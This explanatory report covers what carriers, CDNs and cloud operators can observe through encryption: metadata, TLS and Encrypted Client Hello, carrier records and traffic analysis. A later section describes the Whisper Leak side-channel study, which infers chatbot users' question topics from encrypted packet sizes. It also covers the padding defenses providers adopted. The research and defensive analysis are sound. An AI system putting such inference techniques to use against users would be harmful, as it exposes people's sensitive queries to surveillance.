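# What encryption and metadata allow the operator of a network hub to observe

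## Hubs, content, metadata and keys

A network hub is a firm or system through which a large share of a network's traffic, payments or computation passes. Telecom carriers, cloud providers and payment processors are all hubs. They handle data that belongs to other people, and encryption keeps part of that data unreadable to them. How much depends on the kind of encryption, who has the keys, and what the hub must do with the data to provide its service. The operator of a hub is whoever runs its systems, including any software that acts with the hub's permissions.

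A carrier moves packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address, and needs little beyond that address to deliver them. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services stores customers' files and runs their programs on its own machines, so it must hold their data in some form. Of the three, a payment processor needs to know the most about what it handles, because it cannot put a purchase through without knowing the paying account, the merchant and the amount. The *Communications data code of practice* (2025), official guidance on the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, counts internet providers, cloud providers and online payment processors as "telecommunications operators", along with food delivery services and anyone who owns a website.

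### Observing and refusing service

Hubs grow because people join the network that others already use. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) describes how this produced a few very well connected intermediaries in finance and on the internet. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, served about 500 firms in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. Roughly 300 undersea cables carried 97 percent of internet traffic between continents. The paper's claim that 70 percent of web traffic goes through Amazon's Northern Virginia data centers is less reliable, because it rests on a 2016 magazine article whose headline concerns Loudoun County as a whole.

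Farrell and Newman distinguish two kinds of power that such a position gives. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can watch everyone else, is the ability to learn from what flows through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the ability to cut others off from the hub or penalize their use of it. SWIFT has been used for both. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed its records and searched them for terrorist financing. In 2012, European Union rules forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

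Their theory is about states that have jurisdiction over a hub. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) gives a broader definition, in which any "actor" with the right position in a network can exploit it, including the hub's own operator. Only the panopticon effect matters for what follows, because encryption has little bearing on the power to refuse service. A hub can disconnect a bank without reading any of its messages.

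In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and not a data processor. That label concerned SWIFT's legal duties and did not change what was on its computers, so SWIFT still had records to hand over when the subpoenas came later.

### Encryption and keys

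Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext, which looks like random noise to anyone without the key. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. The key is a random number, commonly 128 or 256 bits long. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try one by one. Symmetric encryption is fast, and nearly all bulk encryption uses it. However, both parties need the same key, and the only path for sharing it may run through the hub.

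Public-key exchange solves this problem. In the method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, two people, Alice and Bob, openly agree on a prime number and a base, say 23 and 5. Alice picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob does the same with his secret, 15, and sends back 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, and Bob raises 8 to the power 15. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, from which they derive their symmetric key. A carrier that relayed the whole exchange has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not 6, 15 or 2. With numbers this small, it could find the secrets by trial. Real systems use primes of more than 600 digits, or an equivalent built on elliptic curves, and their security depends on how hard it is to reverse the arithmetic.

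However, Bob cannot tell whether the 8 came from Alice. A hub between them could therefore run one exchange with Alice and another with Bob, then decrypt, read and re-encrypt every message it passes between them.

If Alice digitally signs the 8, Bob can detect a substitute. She keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. She computes a signature from the message and her private key. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. Bob must already have Alice's genuine public key, however, and whoever hands out public keys could give him a false one. On the web, certificates address this risk in the opening handshake of TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and sites.

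### Where the data is readable

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, describes data as in transit while it crosses a network, at rest while it is stored, and in use while a computer processes it. Encrypting data in transit and at rest is routine. Encrypting data in use is harder because an ordinary program can only search, compare or add up values that are readable in the machine's memory. Homomorphic encryption is an exception because it computes directly on ciphertext, but it is so slow that it remains a specialty. A hospital's records may therefore be encrypted on the way to a cloud provider and on its disks, but still be readable on the provider's hardware every time someone looks up a patient. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes this exposure in *Confidential computing*. Confidential computing is meant to remove it by using memory that the hardware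 protects even from the machine's operator.

An endpoint is a device or server that encrypts or decrypts data, so the data is readable there. To determine what a hub can read, it is usually enough to ask where the readable data exists, who holds the key, and who can change the software that handles the data.

Suppose a company keeps its payroll files with a cloud provider. If the provider encrypts its disks with its own key, someone who steals a disk can't read the files, but the provider can read them at any time. If the company instead encrypts the files on a laptop and keeps the key there, the files are readable only on the laptop. If the provider also wrote the backup program that does the encrypting, it still can't read the files today, but its next update could copy the key. Control of the software is easy to overlook because it makes no difference until someone uses it.

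### Content and metadata

Content is the substance of a message, file or computation. Metadata is everything else about it, such as the parties, the time, the size and the place. The distinction seems obvious for a postcard or a telephone call, and lawmakers have tried to define it in law.

In American law, "contents" means information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The U.S. Department of Justice notes in *Definition—"Contents"* that this leaves out the identity of the parties and the fact that they communicated, both of which the original Wiretap Act of 1968 counted as contents. The British definition, in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Investigatory Powers Act, covers any element of a communication that reveals something of its meaning, but excludes meaning that arises from the fact of the communication or from data about its transmission.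 The British *Notices regime code of practice* calls this excluded meaning "inferred meaning". An analyst may learn a good deal from the fact that someone called a cancer ward at three in the morning, but that fact is still legally communications data, the British term for metadata.

These definitions determine what the police need a warrant for. They are a poor guide to what an operator can read, partly because the same item can be content or metadata depending on who handles it. *It's Too Complicated* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from the American telephone network. In the years after 1979, a customer who wanted cheap long-distance service from MCI or Sprint dialed a local number to reach that company, then an account code, then the number of the person to call. The local telephone company treated only the first number as an address and passed on the remaining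 digits as it would pass on speech, while MCI treated those digits as the address.

Bellovin and colleagues generalize from this by calling data "architectural content" when a given party transports it unexamined, and "architectural metadata" when that party's layer of the network uses it. An internet router needs the IP address, the numerical address of the destination machine. The rest of the packet is content to the router, including fields that the receiving computer will treat as addressing. But a carrier can also read data it doesn't need. A router doesn't need port numbers to deliver a packet, yet many carriers log them in their traffic statistics. These numbers often indicate whether a connection is for web pages or for email.

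In the made-up web address health.example/conditions/hiv, the part before the first slash is the host, which the browser must translate into an IP address to connect. The rest is the path, which requests a particular page from the site. Bellovin and colleagues always treat the path as content and generally treat the host as addressing. On an encrypted connection, a carrier may learn the host, which reveals that someone visited a health site, but it does not see the path. The site's operator sees both. The division between content and addressing fails if the host is hiv-clinic.example, because the host then reveals the subject. The path can also reach parties the user did not expect. When Bellovin and colleagues searched Google for "what is metadata", the result that appeared to lead to Wikipedia led first to another Google address that contained the address of the Wikipedia page.

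Email, like paper mail, has an envelope and a letter. The envelope holds the sender's and recipient's addresses, which mail servers pass each other in a short opening exchange and use for delivery. The "From", "To" and "Subject" lines that people see are part of the letter and need not match the envelope. Bellovin and colleagues show a message that would appear to its reader to come from J. Edgar Hoover at the FBI, although its envelope carries the address of one of their own machines. In 2005 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that the subject line was content but that the visible "From" and "To" lines were addressing. Bellovin and colleagues think the court got the second part wrong, because the servers do not use those lines for delivery. The distinction matters a great deal for a warrant, but it does not affect what the mail provider can read. Unless the sender encrypted the message,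 the provider's server holds the subject line in the same readable form as the addresses.

A payment to a clinic creates a record of the payer, the payee, the amount and the date. These fields are metadata about the patient's medical visit, since they contain no diagnosis, but they are also the full content of the payment instruction, and the payment processor must read them to carry it out. A carrier between the clinic's card terminal and the processor sees only an encrypted connection. The processor learns little about the patient's health from a payment to a general hospital, but if a fertility clinic charges the same card every month, it can guess that the patient is having fertility treatment.

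Bellovin and colleagues conclude that the old distinction between content and metadata no longer works as a legal rule for the internet, though they accept that there are still meaningful lines between kinds of data. The distinction is still usable for describing a hub, provided one specifies each time which party the item is content for.

### Observation, inference and interference

An operator can learn something by reading it, by inferring it, or by changing the system so that it becomes readable. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance*, which Barnes, Schneier and colleagues (2015) wrote for the Internet Architecture Board after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, defines similar categories. In passive observation, the operator takes information directly from what already passes through the hub. For example, an operator whose mail server logs that alice@example.com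 wrote to bob@example.com is observing passively.

Inference derives new information from such observations. Barnes and colleagues describe an eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted web page but works out which page a person opened by comparing the number of bytes sent with the known sizes of pages on that site. They judge that encryption generally prevents direct observation of content, provided the software and keys are sound, but protects less completely against inference. Much of the useful inference comes from combining sources. For example, a lookup of a site's name followed by a connection to an IP address can reveal which site a person visited, even when the encrypted connection conceals the name.

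Active interference means changing software, keys or routing to obtain data that passive observation does not give. The hub that runs separate key exchanges with Alice and Bob is interfering, and so is the cloud provider whose update copies a customer's key. Barnes and colleagues use a slightly different definition, in which an attack is active only if it alters the flow of packets, so an operator who tampers with a device and then quietly copies the traffic still counts as passive. For the question of what a hub learns in normal operation, tampering with the device belongs with interference, because someone had to decide to do it and the change may leave evidence. Barnes and colleagues similarly note that the people at either end cannot detect a purely passive eavesdropper but may detect one who alters traffic.

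## TLS: what a carrier sees and what the server's operator sees

Suppose someone at home opens the page health.example/conditions/hiv. Their carrier relays every packet of the visit, and TLS determines how much the carrier can read. Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS. *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* compiles figures from Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between many websites and their visitors. It reports that 95 percent of requests used HTTPS, the form of web traffic that runs over TLS. Almost 94 percent of web traffic used either TLS 1.3, the current version, or QUIC, a newer transport protocol with TLS 1.3 built in.

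### One visit, step by step

The visit begins with a lookup in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses. The browser sends the name health.example to a server called a resolver, which returns the address. By default, the carrier usually runs the resolver and the query travels unencrypted, so the carrier can see the name, the time and which customer asked. It can't see the path, because the query doesn't include one. Huston (2026) points out in *Encrypted DNS at OARC 46* that almost every online transaction starts with a DNS query. Anyone who collected all of one person's queries would have a fairly complete picture of what that person does online.

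Encrypted DNS hides a site's name from the carrier only if someone else runs the resolver. With DNS over HTTPS, the browser sends its query to the resolver inside an ordinary TLS connection. If Google or Cloudflare runs the resolver, that company reads the name, and the carrier sees that its customer contacted the resolver. A carrier that runs the resolver itself still reads every name.

The browser then connects to the address it received. With TCP, the older transport protocol, the two machines exchange three short packets before any encryption starts. Every packet shows the IP addresses and port numbers of both ends. The carrier assigned the customer's address, so it can match the connection to an account. The server's address does not always identify the site. Large hosting companies put thousands of sites behind one address, while a clinic that runs its own server may have an address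 to itself.

The browser and the server then agree on keys in the TLS handshake. The browser first sends a message called the ClientHello. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) lists its contents, which include a random number, the encryption methods the browser supports and the browser's half of a public-key exchange like the one between Alice and Bob. The ClientHello normally also contains the site's name, in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI). One server often hosts many sites with different certificates, and it needs the name to choose the right certificate.

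The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its half of the key exchange. The client and server can now compute the same keys, but the carrier cannot. They use these keys to encrypt everything that follows.

The server then sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake so far. A carrier that tried to run one exchange with the browser and another with the server would fail at this point, because it has no certificate for health.example that the browser would accept. An employer can intercept connections this way on computers it manages by installing its own certificate authority, so that the browser trusts the certificates that authority issues. A carrier would need its customers' cooperation to do the same.

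In TLS 1.2, the server sends its certificate unencrypted, so a carrier can also read the site's name there. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate but leaves the SNI readable, since the browser sends it before the two ends share a key. TLS 1.3 also makes a stolen private key less useful, because each connection uses fresh secrets for the key exchange and the server's long-term private key only signs. Someone who recorded traffic and later stole that key could impersonate the site but not decrypt the recordings.

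QUIC combines the connection and the handshake and encrypts even the first packet, but anyone on the path can still read the site name in the SNI. *Site names in QUIC connections and a report of forged-packet blocking* (2026) explains that the key for the first packet comes from a fixed value printed in the standard and a connection ID that the packet carries unencrypted, so anyone who sees the packet can compute the key. Chinese censorship equipment has done this at scale since April 2024 to filter connections by site name. Any carrier could read the name the same way, since it takes only passive observation.

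After the handshake, the browser sends a request containing the path, anything the person typed into a form, and cookies, the small identifiers that keep someone logged in. The server sends back the page. The carrier can read none of this, but it sees how many bytes went in each direction and when. Rescorla notes that TLS does not hide the length of the data, though either end may add padding to make it harder to infer anything from the size.

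If the carrier logged the visit, it might record that a certain customer connected to health.example at 9:14 p.m. and received 1.8 megabytes over 40 seconds. If the site's name is sensitive, that record is enough to expose the visitor. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked US agencies to hide their site names from people monitoring internet traffic (Keith, 2026, *Sen. Wyden*). He warned that 350 federal web addresses exposed their visitors in this way. These included an address for sending tips to the FBI and a crisis site for veterans (Amir, 2026, *FBI tip line and veterans crisis site among 350 federal web addresses*).

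### Encrypted Client Hello

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is a TLS extension that hides the site's name during the handshake. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published it in March 2026 as RFC 9849. The browser has to encrypt its first message before it and the site share a key, so the site publishes a public key in DNS, where the browser can get it along with the IP address.

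*Encrypted Client Hello* (Ullrich, 2026) shows the record for dshield.org, a site behind Cloudflare. The record contains several IP addresses and a short encoded string, which holds a 32-byte public key and the name cloudflare-ech.com.

The browser uses these to write two ClientHello messages, as *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies. The inner one contains the real name, dshield.org. The outer one contains the public name, cloudflare-ech.com, together with the inner message encrypted under the published key. The carrier can read only the outer name. Cloudflare's server decrypts the inner message and continues the handshake with it. If the browser has an outdated key, the server completes the handshake under the public name and sends the current key. The browser then tries again, without sending any request over the failed connection.

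Rescorla and colleagues call the sites that a carrier cannot tell apart in this way an anonymity set. The carrier learns that its customer visited one of them. If a provider gives every site a different key, each set contains only one site, because the carrier can see in the outer message which key the browser used.

ECH is of little use without encrypted DNS. If the browser asks for dshield.org in an unencrypted query, the carrier reads the name before the handshake begins. The carrier could also remove the ECH key from the DNS answer, so that the browser sends an ordinary ClientHello, or replace it with a key of its own and decrypt the inner message. Rescorla and colleagues acknowledge both attacks. They argue that ECH hardly makes matters worse, because someone who controls a person's DNS answers could already give every site its own IP address and identify visits by those addresses.

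A site that is alone on its IP address also gains little from ECH, which leaves the address readable. The carrier can look up in advance which names belong to which addresses. If hiv-clinic.example is the only site at its address, the address identifies it as well as the name would. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) makes this point about spies who want to record only the connections most worth decrypting later. ECH hinders them when the target shares its addresses with many other sites, which usually requires putting it behind a large provider.

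### How much ECH hides in practice

The most thorough measurement is in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, a paper by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues for the 2026 IFIP Networking conference. They checked the DNS records of 13.4 million domains repeatedly between August 2024 and February 2025. By the end, 1.1 million of the domains, or 8.2 percent, had ECH. Cloudflare accounted for 99.99 percent of these, mainly because it had turned ECH on by default for customers on its free plan. More than a million domains often shared one Cloudflare key. Outside Cloudflare, the groups sharing a key were much smaller, and in some cases the outer name was the name of the site itself.

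Only 15 of the 1.1 million records had DNSSEC signatures, which let a resolver or browser detect a forged DNS answer. For nearly all ECH sites, then, only an encrypted connection to an outside resolver protects against a carrier that removes or replaces keys.

Hajda and colleagues studied ECH use in browsers with data from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. On a typical day between April and September 2025, about 21 percent of Firefox clients used ECH at least once. This figure is rough and could be too high or too low, because it is a ratio of two counts that are both lower bounds. It is also a poor measure of how much of a person's browsing ECH protects. Firefox made roughly 180 million real ECH handshakes a day over TCP, and more than 60 billion with a dummy ECH field, which browsers add to ordinary connections so that real use doesn't stand out. That is about one real handshake for every 330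 dummies.

Hajda and colleagues then used Firefox, set to prefer encrypted DNS, to load 150,778 popular sites that advertised ECH. The first connection hid the site's name in 97 percent of cases. Later connections were worse, because a page usually fetches images, scripts and data from other addresses, often under the same domain. Counting these, 8.9 percent of sites exposed their domain at least once, through a failure of ECH, encrypted DNS or both. On 5,207 sites, about 3.5 percent, ECH worked for some part of the domain but consistently failed for a subdomain. The most common such subdomain was "www", which identifies the site just as the main name does.

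Almost every page load (99.74 percent) exposed the name of at least one outside service, such as an advertising or analytics company. These names do not directly reveal the site, and Hajda and colleagues leave open whether an observer could identify it from the combination of names. They tested only the initial page load with one browser setup, and they expect longer visits to expose more.

Support has widened since then, though mostly in software that people have yet to install. OpenSSL (2026), whose encryption library runs on most web servers, announced ECH support in March. Ristić (2026), in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, reported at the end of April that the web server Nginx had added support, but that Cloudflare was still the only provider offering ECH. He expects the new OpenSSL to take years to reach most servers. Moon (2026), in *Google deploys support for Encrypted Client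 Hello on Android 17*, reports that Google deployed ECH support on Android 17 in August. These phones can use ECH with any site that offers it, but the growth that matters most for carriers would have to come from hosting companies other than Cloudflare.

ECH is also easy to block. Every ECH connection to Cloudflare shows the same outer name, and Russia drops connections that contain it. Hajda and colleagues cite *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention* (Niere, Lange and colleagues, 2025) for this, and add that China and Iran appear to target encrypted DNS instead.

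### The network operators' case against ECH

Many network operators read the SNI and do not want to lose access to it. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Vixie and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose contributors include staff of Vodafone, Telefónica and the security vendor Broadcom, sets out the operators' case. Schools use site names to filter what pupils can open, sometimes as a condition of funding. Companies use them to spot machines that contact known malicious sites. In many countries carriers must block sites on official lists, and may face penalties if they don't.

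A carrier that cannot read the name may block the whole IP address, which also blocks every other site that shares it. Campling and colleagues also warn that ECH could reduce privacy. Many company filters use the name to decide which connections not to decrypt, and without it a company may decrypt all of them. They also object that browsers may turn ECH on without the device owner's knowledge, whereas people usually choose to use a VPN.

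Defenders of ECH reply that anyone on the path can read the SNI, so leaving it readable for a school filter also leaves it readable for a censor. Ristić accepts that companies may have legitimate reasons to monitor their networks, but takes Russia's reaction as proof that people need ECH. Rescorla and colleagues note that a company can switch ECH off on devices it manages. The conflict remains for devices the network's operator doesn't manage, such as pupils' own phones and nearly everything on a carrier's network.

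The over-blocking is also real. Ristić notes that major parts of Cloudflare's network stop working in Spain whenever a football match is on, because of efforts to block pirate streams. The argument from malware is weaker. Campling and colleagues concede that the SNI can differ from a connection's true destination, and that filters have to check it against other signals. A program designed to evade a filter can put a false name in the SNI, but an ordinary browser has no reason to, so the SNI is much better for seeing what ordinary people visit than for catching attackers.

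### Where TLS ends

TLS protects data between the two ends of a connection, and the far end is often a content delivery network (CDN) rather than the website's own server. A CDN is a company, such as Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly, that uses servers in many cities to store copies of pages close to visitors and filter out attacks. The site's owner points the site's DNS record at the CDN and lets the CDN present a certificate for the site's name, so the visitor's browser completes the TLS handshake with the CDN.

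The CDN decrypts the request. If it has a stored copy of the page, it sends that. Otherwise it opens a second connection to the owner's server, passes on the request and relays the reply. While handling the request, the CDN can read in memory everything that TLS hid from the carrier, including the path, form entries, cookies and passwords. This is normal because the CDN can't find the right stored page without reading the path, or recognize an attack hidden in a form without reading the form. Policy and contracts, not encryption, govern how much it records.

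The second connection should also use TLS, but doesn't always. Cloudflare has long offered a "Flexible" setting that encrypts only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. The visitor sees a padlock, but a carrier between Cloudflare and the owner's server can read the whole exchange.

A large part of the web works this way. W3Techs, which surveys website technology, found Cloudflare in front of about a fifth of all websites in late 2025. The scan by Hajda and colleagues supports a figure of that size. In July 2025, 15.6 percent of the responsive domains in a list of the million most popular had ECH, practically all of them at Cloudflare. That is a minimum for Cloudflare's share because it leaves out customers without ECH, and it excludes other CDNs. Neither number measures traffic. Google and Netflix, for example, each count as a handful of sites and run their own delivery networks.

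The statistics that Cloudflare publishes, compiled in close to real time from its web and DNS services, give an idea of how much an operator in this position can see. They include the HTTPS and QUIC figures at the start of this section and an estimate that bots made 35 percent of all requests in the third quarter of 2026. The statistics are aggregates, but Cloudflare derives them from individual requests.

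A CDN such as Cloudflare has to know which site a visitor wants, with or without ECH, so the extension gives it no new information. Cloudflare's *Encrypted Client Hello* (2023) presents ECH as a way to stop networks from snooping on which websites people visit. That is a fair description for sites already behind Cloudflare, as long as DNS is encrypted too, because fewer parties can read the site's name. However, a Firefox user with the default encrypted resolver now sends Cloudflare both the lookup and the request, whereas previously the carrier would have handled the lookup.

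Encrypted Client Hello is a worse trade for a small site that runs its own server. To hide its name from the carrier among those of many other sites, it has to move behind a large provider, which can then usually read its visitors' requests. Homer (2026), in *Encrypted Client Hello*, calls the extension a "Big Tech privacy fix" for this kind of reason.

The standard also allows what Rescorla and colleagues call split mode, in which the provider decrypts only the inner ClientHello, learns which site the visitor wants, and relays the rest of the connection to the site's own server. The provider can't read the content, so it can't store pages or inspect requests, which are the services most customers want from a CDN.

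A provider willing to interfere could also use ECH to track people. Rescorla and colleagues describe a provider that publishes a different key to each visitor and later recognizes visitors by the key they use. They think it would be hard to track any one person this way for long, because DNS resolvers store answers and give the same one to many users.

### What carriers hold that TLS never touches

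Ordinary phone calls and text messages do not use TLS. A mobile phone encrypts its radio signal, which stops people nearby from listening in, but that encryption ends inside the carrier's network. The carrier's message center stores each text, including login codes from banks and email services, in readable form until the recipient's phone can receive it. Call audio also passes through the carrier's equipment in a form the carrier can decode. Carriers do not normally record calls, but they could without breaking any encryption, and since 1994 US law has required them to be able to intercept calls when a court orders it.

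For every call, the network creates a call detail record that lists the calling and called numbers, the start time and the duration. On a mobile network, the record usually also includes the cell that handled the call, an identifier for the handset, and the IMSI, a number on the SIM card that identifies the subscriber. Carriers need these records for billing, and US rules require them to keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months. The customer's account adds a name, an address and payment details. The same account links an IP address in a log of web connections to a person.

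To make a phone ring, a mobile carrier has to know roughly where it is, so an idle phone signals the network when it moves from one group of cells to another. Whenever the phone makes a call or transfers data, the carrier knows the exact cell, which may cover a few city blocks or many miles of countryside. In *Carpenter v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018, the police had obtained 12,898 location points for one man over 127 days, about 100 a day, from records his carriers already had.

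Outsiders can sometimes get location data from a carrier without breaking into it. Carriers send each other signaling messages to find phones that are roaming, and many networks answer these requests with little checking. Ristić summarizes a 2026 investigation by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, into two surveillance operations that used such messages to track people around the world. One operation also sent text messages that made SIM cards silently return their location.

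The best evidence of what carriers' systems contain comes from breaches by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. US officials disclosed in late 2024 that the group had broken into several American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon. In a joint statement on November 13, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests, and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine affected companies. Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, said the hackers could locate millions of people and record phone calls at will.

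Neuberger's statement describes what the hackers were able to do, which was much more than what they took, as described in the joint statement. Her statement is also the better guide to what a carrier's own operator could do, because the hackers got their power by breaking into systems the carriers already ran. In one case, she said, a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers.

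In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which the carrier never has the key. Following that advice hides the content of messages and calls from the carrier, but the phone must still report its location to the network.

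## Inferring content from the size and timing of encrypted traffic

A carrier can't see which page of health.example someone opened over TLS, but it can see how many bytes came back and when. Traffic analysis, which requires only passive observation, uses the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets to infer what they contain or what the user was doing.

### Why encryption leaks size

The ciphers in TLS 1.3 use the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits, then combine one bit of the stream with each bit of data. The output is exactly as long as the input. TLS also adds a header and a code that detects tampering, which take up the same number of bytes every time:

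size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + constant

Some older ciphers rounded every message up to a multiple of 16 bytes, which blurred the size slightly.

TLS 1.3 encrypts the same text differently each time, according to *SoK*, a survey of programs that classify traffic (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi et al., 2025). An observer can therefore learn nothing from the encrypted bytes except their length.

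The eavesdropper that Barnes and colleagues describe can sometimes identify a web page from the lengths of the encrypted items the page loads. If a visit to health.example returns items of 14, 88 and 131 kilobytes in that order, perhaps only one of the site's pages matches.

Exact matching soon fails, because pages change and networks delay or regroup packets. Observers therefore train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples. They open the target pages many times from their own computers and turn each visit into a list of numbers, such as the size of each packet and the gap before the next one. They add recordings of other traffic and adjust the program until it gives the target visits high scores and the rest low ones. The program then flags any stranger's traffic that scores above a chosen threshold.

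Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. A higher threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall.

### Guessing what someone asked a chatbot

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most chatbots send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready, so packet sizes vary with the lengths of successive tokens. In 2024 Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky used these lengths to reconstruct plausible text for many answers.

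In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to infer only the topic of the user's question. They tested 28 models from providers including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Mistral. They had a language model generate 100 phrasings of one question, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each phrasing to each model 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. Extra spaces made every query unique, so that providers would not answer from a stored copy.

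They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and gaps. One was a small language model that processed each size or gap as if it were a word. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing, to see whether the classifiers could recognize wordings absent from the training data.

Their main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. A score of 100 percent means some threshold catches every target conversation without a false alarm. Random guessing scores about the base rate, the share of all cases that are targets.

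McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98 percent, but the scores they list show 12 above 98 percent and 17 above 97. Size mattered more than timing for most of these models. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100 percent and timing alone gave at most 64. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 percent, and Amazon's Nova models between 71 and 78.

These scores come from tests in which nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. A rare topic would make up a far smaller share of the conversations a carrier sees, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected the precision if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic. The table gives their results for six of the models.

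| Model | AUPRC | Projected precision at 20% recall | Projected precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98.0% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (hosted by Microsoft) | 93.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 models, projected precision was 100 percent at 5 to 20 percent recall. Microsoft, where both researchers work, concluded in its announcement that a carrier or government agency could "reliably identify" people who ask a chatbot about a given sensitive topic.

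### What zero false alarms can establish

The projection is based on a small sample. The paper does not give the number of unrelated conversations in each test, but the results imply it. For several models, precision drops from 100 percent to exactly 10.5 percent as recall rises from 20 to 50 percent. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of 11,716, would produce that figure.

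So a projected precision of 100 percent means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,340 tries. Its true false-positive rate, the share of unrelated conversations it wrongly flags, could still be above zero. By a standard rule of thumb, if no errors occur in n tries, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, which here is about 0.13 percent.

At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 13 false alarms. If there were one target conversation among them, a classifier with 20 percent recall would have a one-in-five chance of flagging it, for an average precision of about 1.5 percent. The experiment is therefore consistent with any precision from 1.5 to 100 percent. Even if the five repeated trials had covered all 11,716 unrelated questions without a false alarm, the lower end would rise only to about 7 percent. Showing that at least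 half of all flags are correct would have required testing about 150,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

McDonald and Bar Or say they are extrapolating and advise a conservative reading. They also expect a real attacker to do better in some ways, since the attacker could have more training data, longer conversations and several conversations from the same person. In a larger experiment with 121,111 recordings from GPT-4o, the attack kept improving as they added data.

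By contrast, the choice of background questions makes the classifier's task easier, because a random sample from Quora contains few questions that resemble the target. A question about whether tax evasion is legal may well get an answer similar in length and structure to the answer to a target question, and the experiment doesn't show how often the classifier would confuse the two. It shows that packet sizes reveal something about the topic for most of these models, but not that a carrier could search millions of conversations for a rare topic.

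### Padding, batching and fake packets

Providers can hide packet sizes by adding filler. The strongest defense is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, but this wastes bandwidth and slows the answers. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses with less overhead.

Random padding, which adds filler of varying length to each message, reduced the attack's AUPRC on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested with batching, but on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent, and the researchers don't know why. The third defense, inserting fake packets at random moments, cut the score on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 98.1 to 93.3 percent and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

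These seemingly small reductions matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the table above, the model with an AUPRC of 93.4 percent already has a projected precision of only 1.5 percent at 20 percent recall. This supports McDonald and Bar Or's judgment that padding probably removes the practical risk for now, although it leaves a measurable signal.

OpenAI and xAI deployed defenses in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several had not replied by November. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in batches, probably to reduce the number of messages rather than for security. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, which may explain part of its low score. McDonald and Bar Or collected all their data before the fixes, so the scores apply to unprotected services.

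Users can also turn streaming off where a service allows it, so that the answer arrives in one piece. Microsoft also suggests using a VPN, which makes it harder for the carrier to tell which service someone is using, but the VPN's operator can then observe the size and timing of the traffic.

### Website fingerprinting on Tor

Website fingerprinting applies the same method to web pages. On an ordinary connection, the carrier can usually read the site's name, so fingerprinting is most useful for identifying individual pages within a site and sites that use ECH. Researchers mostly study it on Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides which sites its users visit.

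Tor sends traffic through three relays. The operator of the first, called the guard, can see the user's IP address, and the operator of the last, called the exit, can see the destination. Tor cuts all traffic into cells of about 512 bytes, so a cell's size reveals nothing about its contents. The guard's operator and the user's carrier can still count the cells and see their direction and timing.

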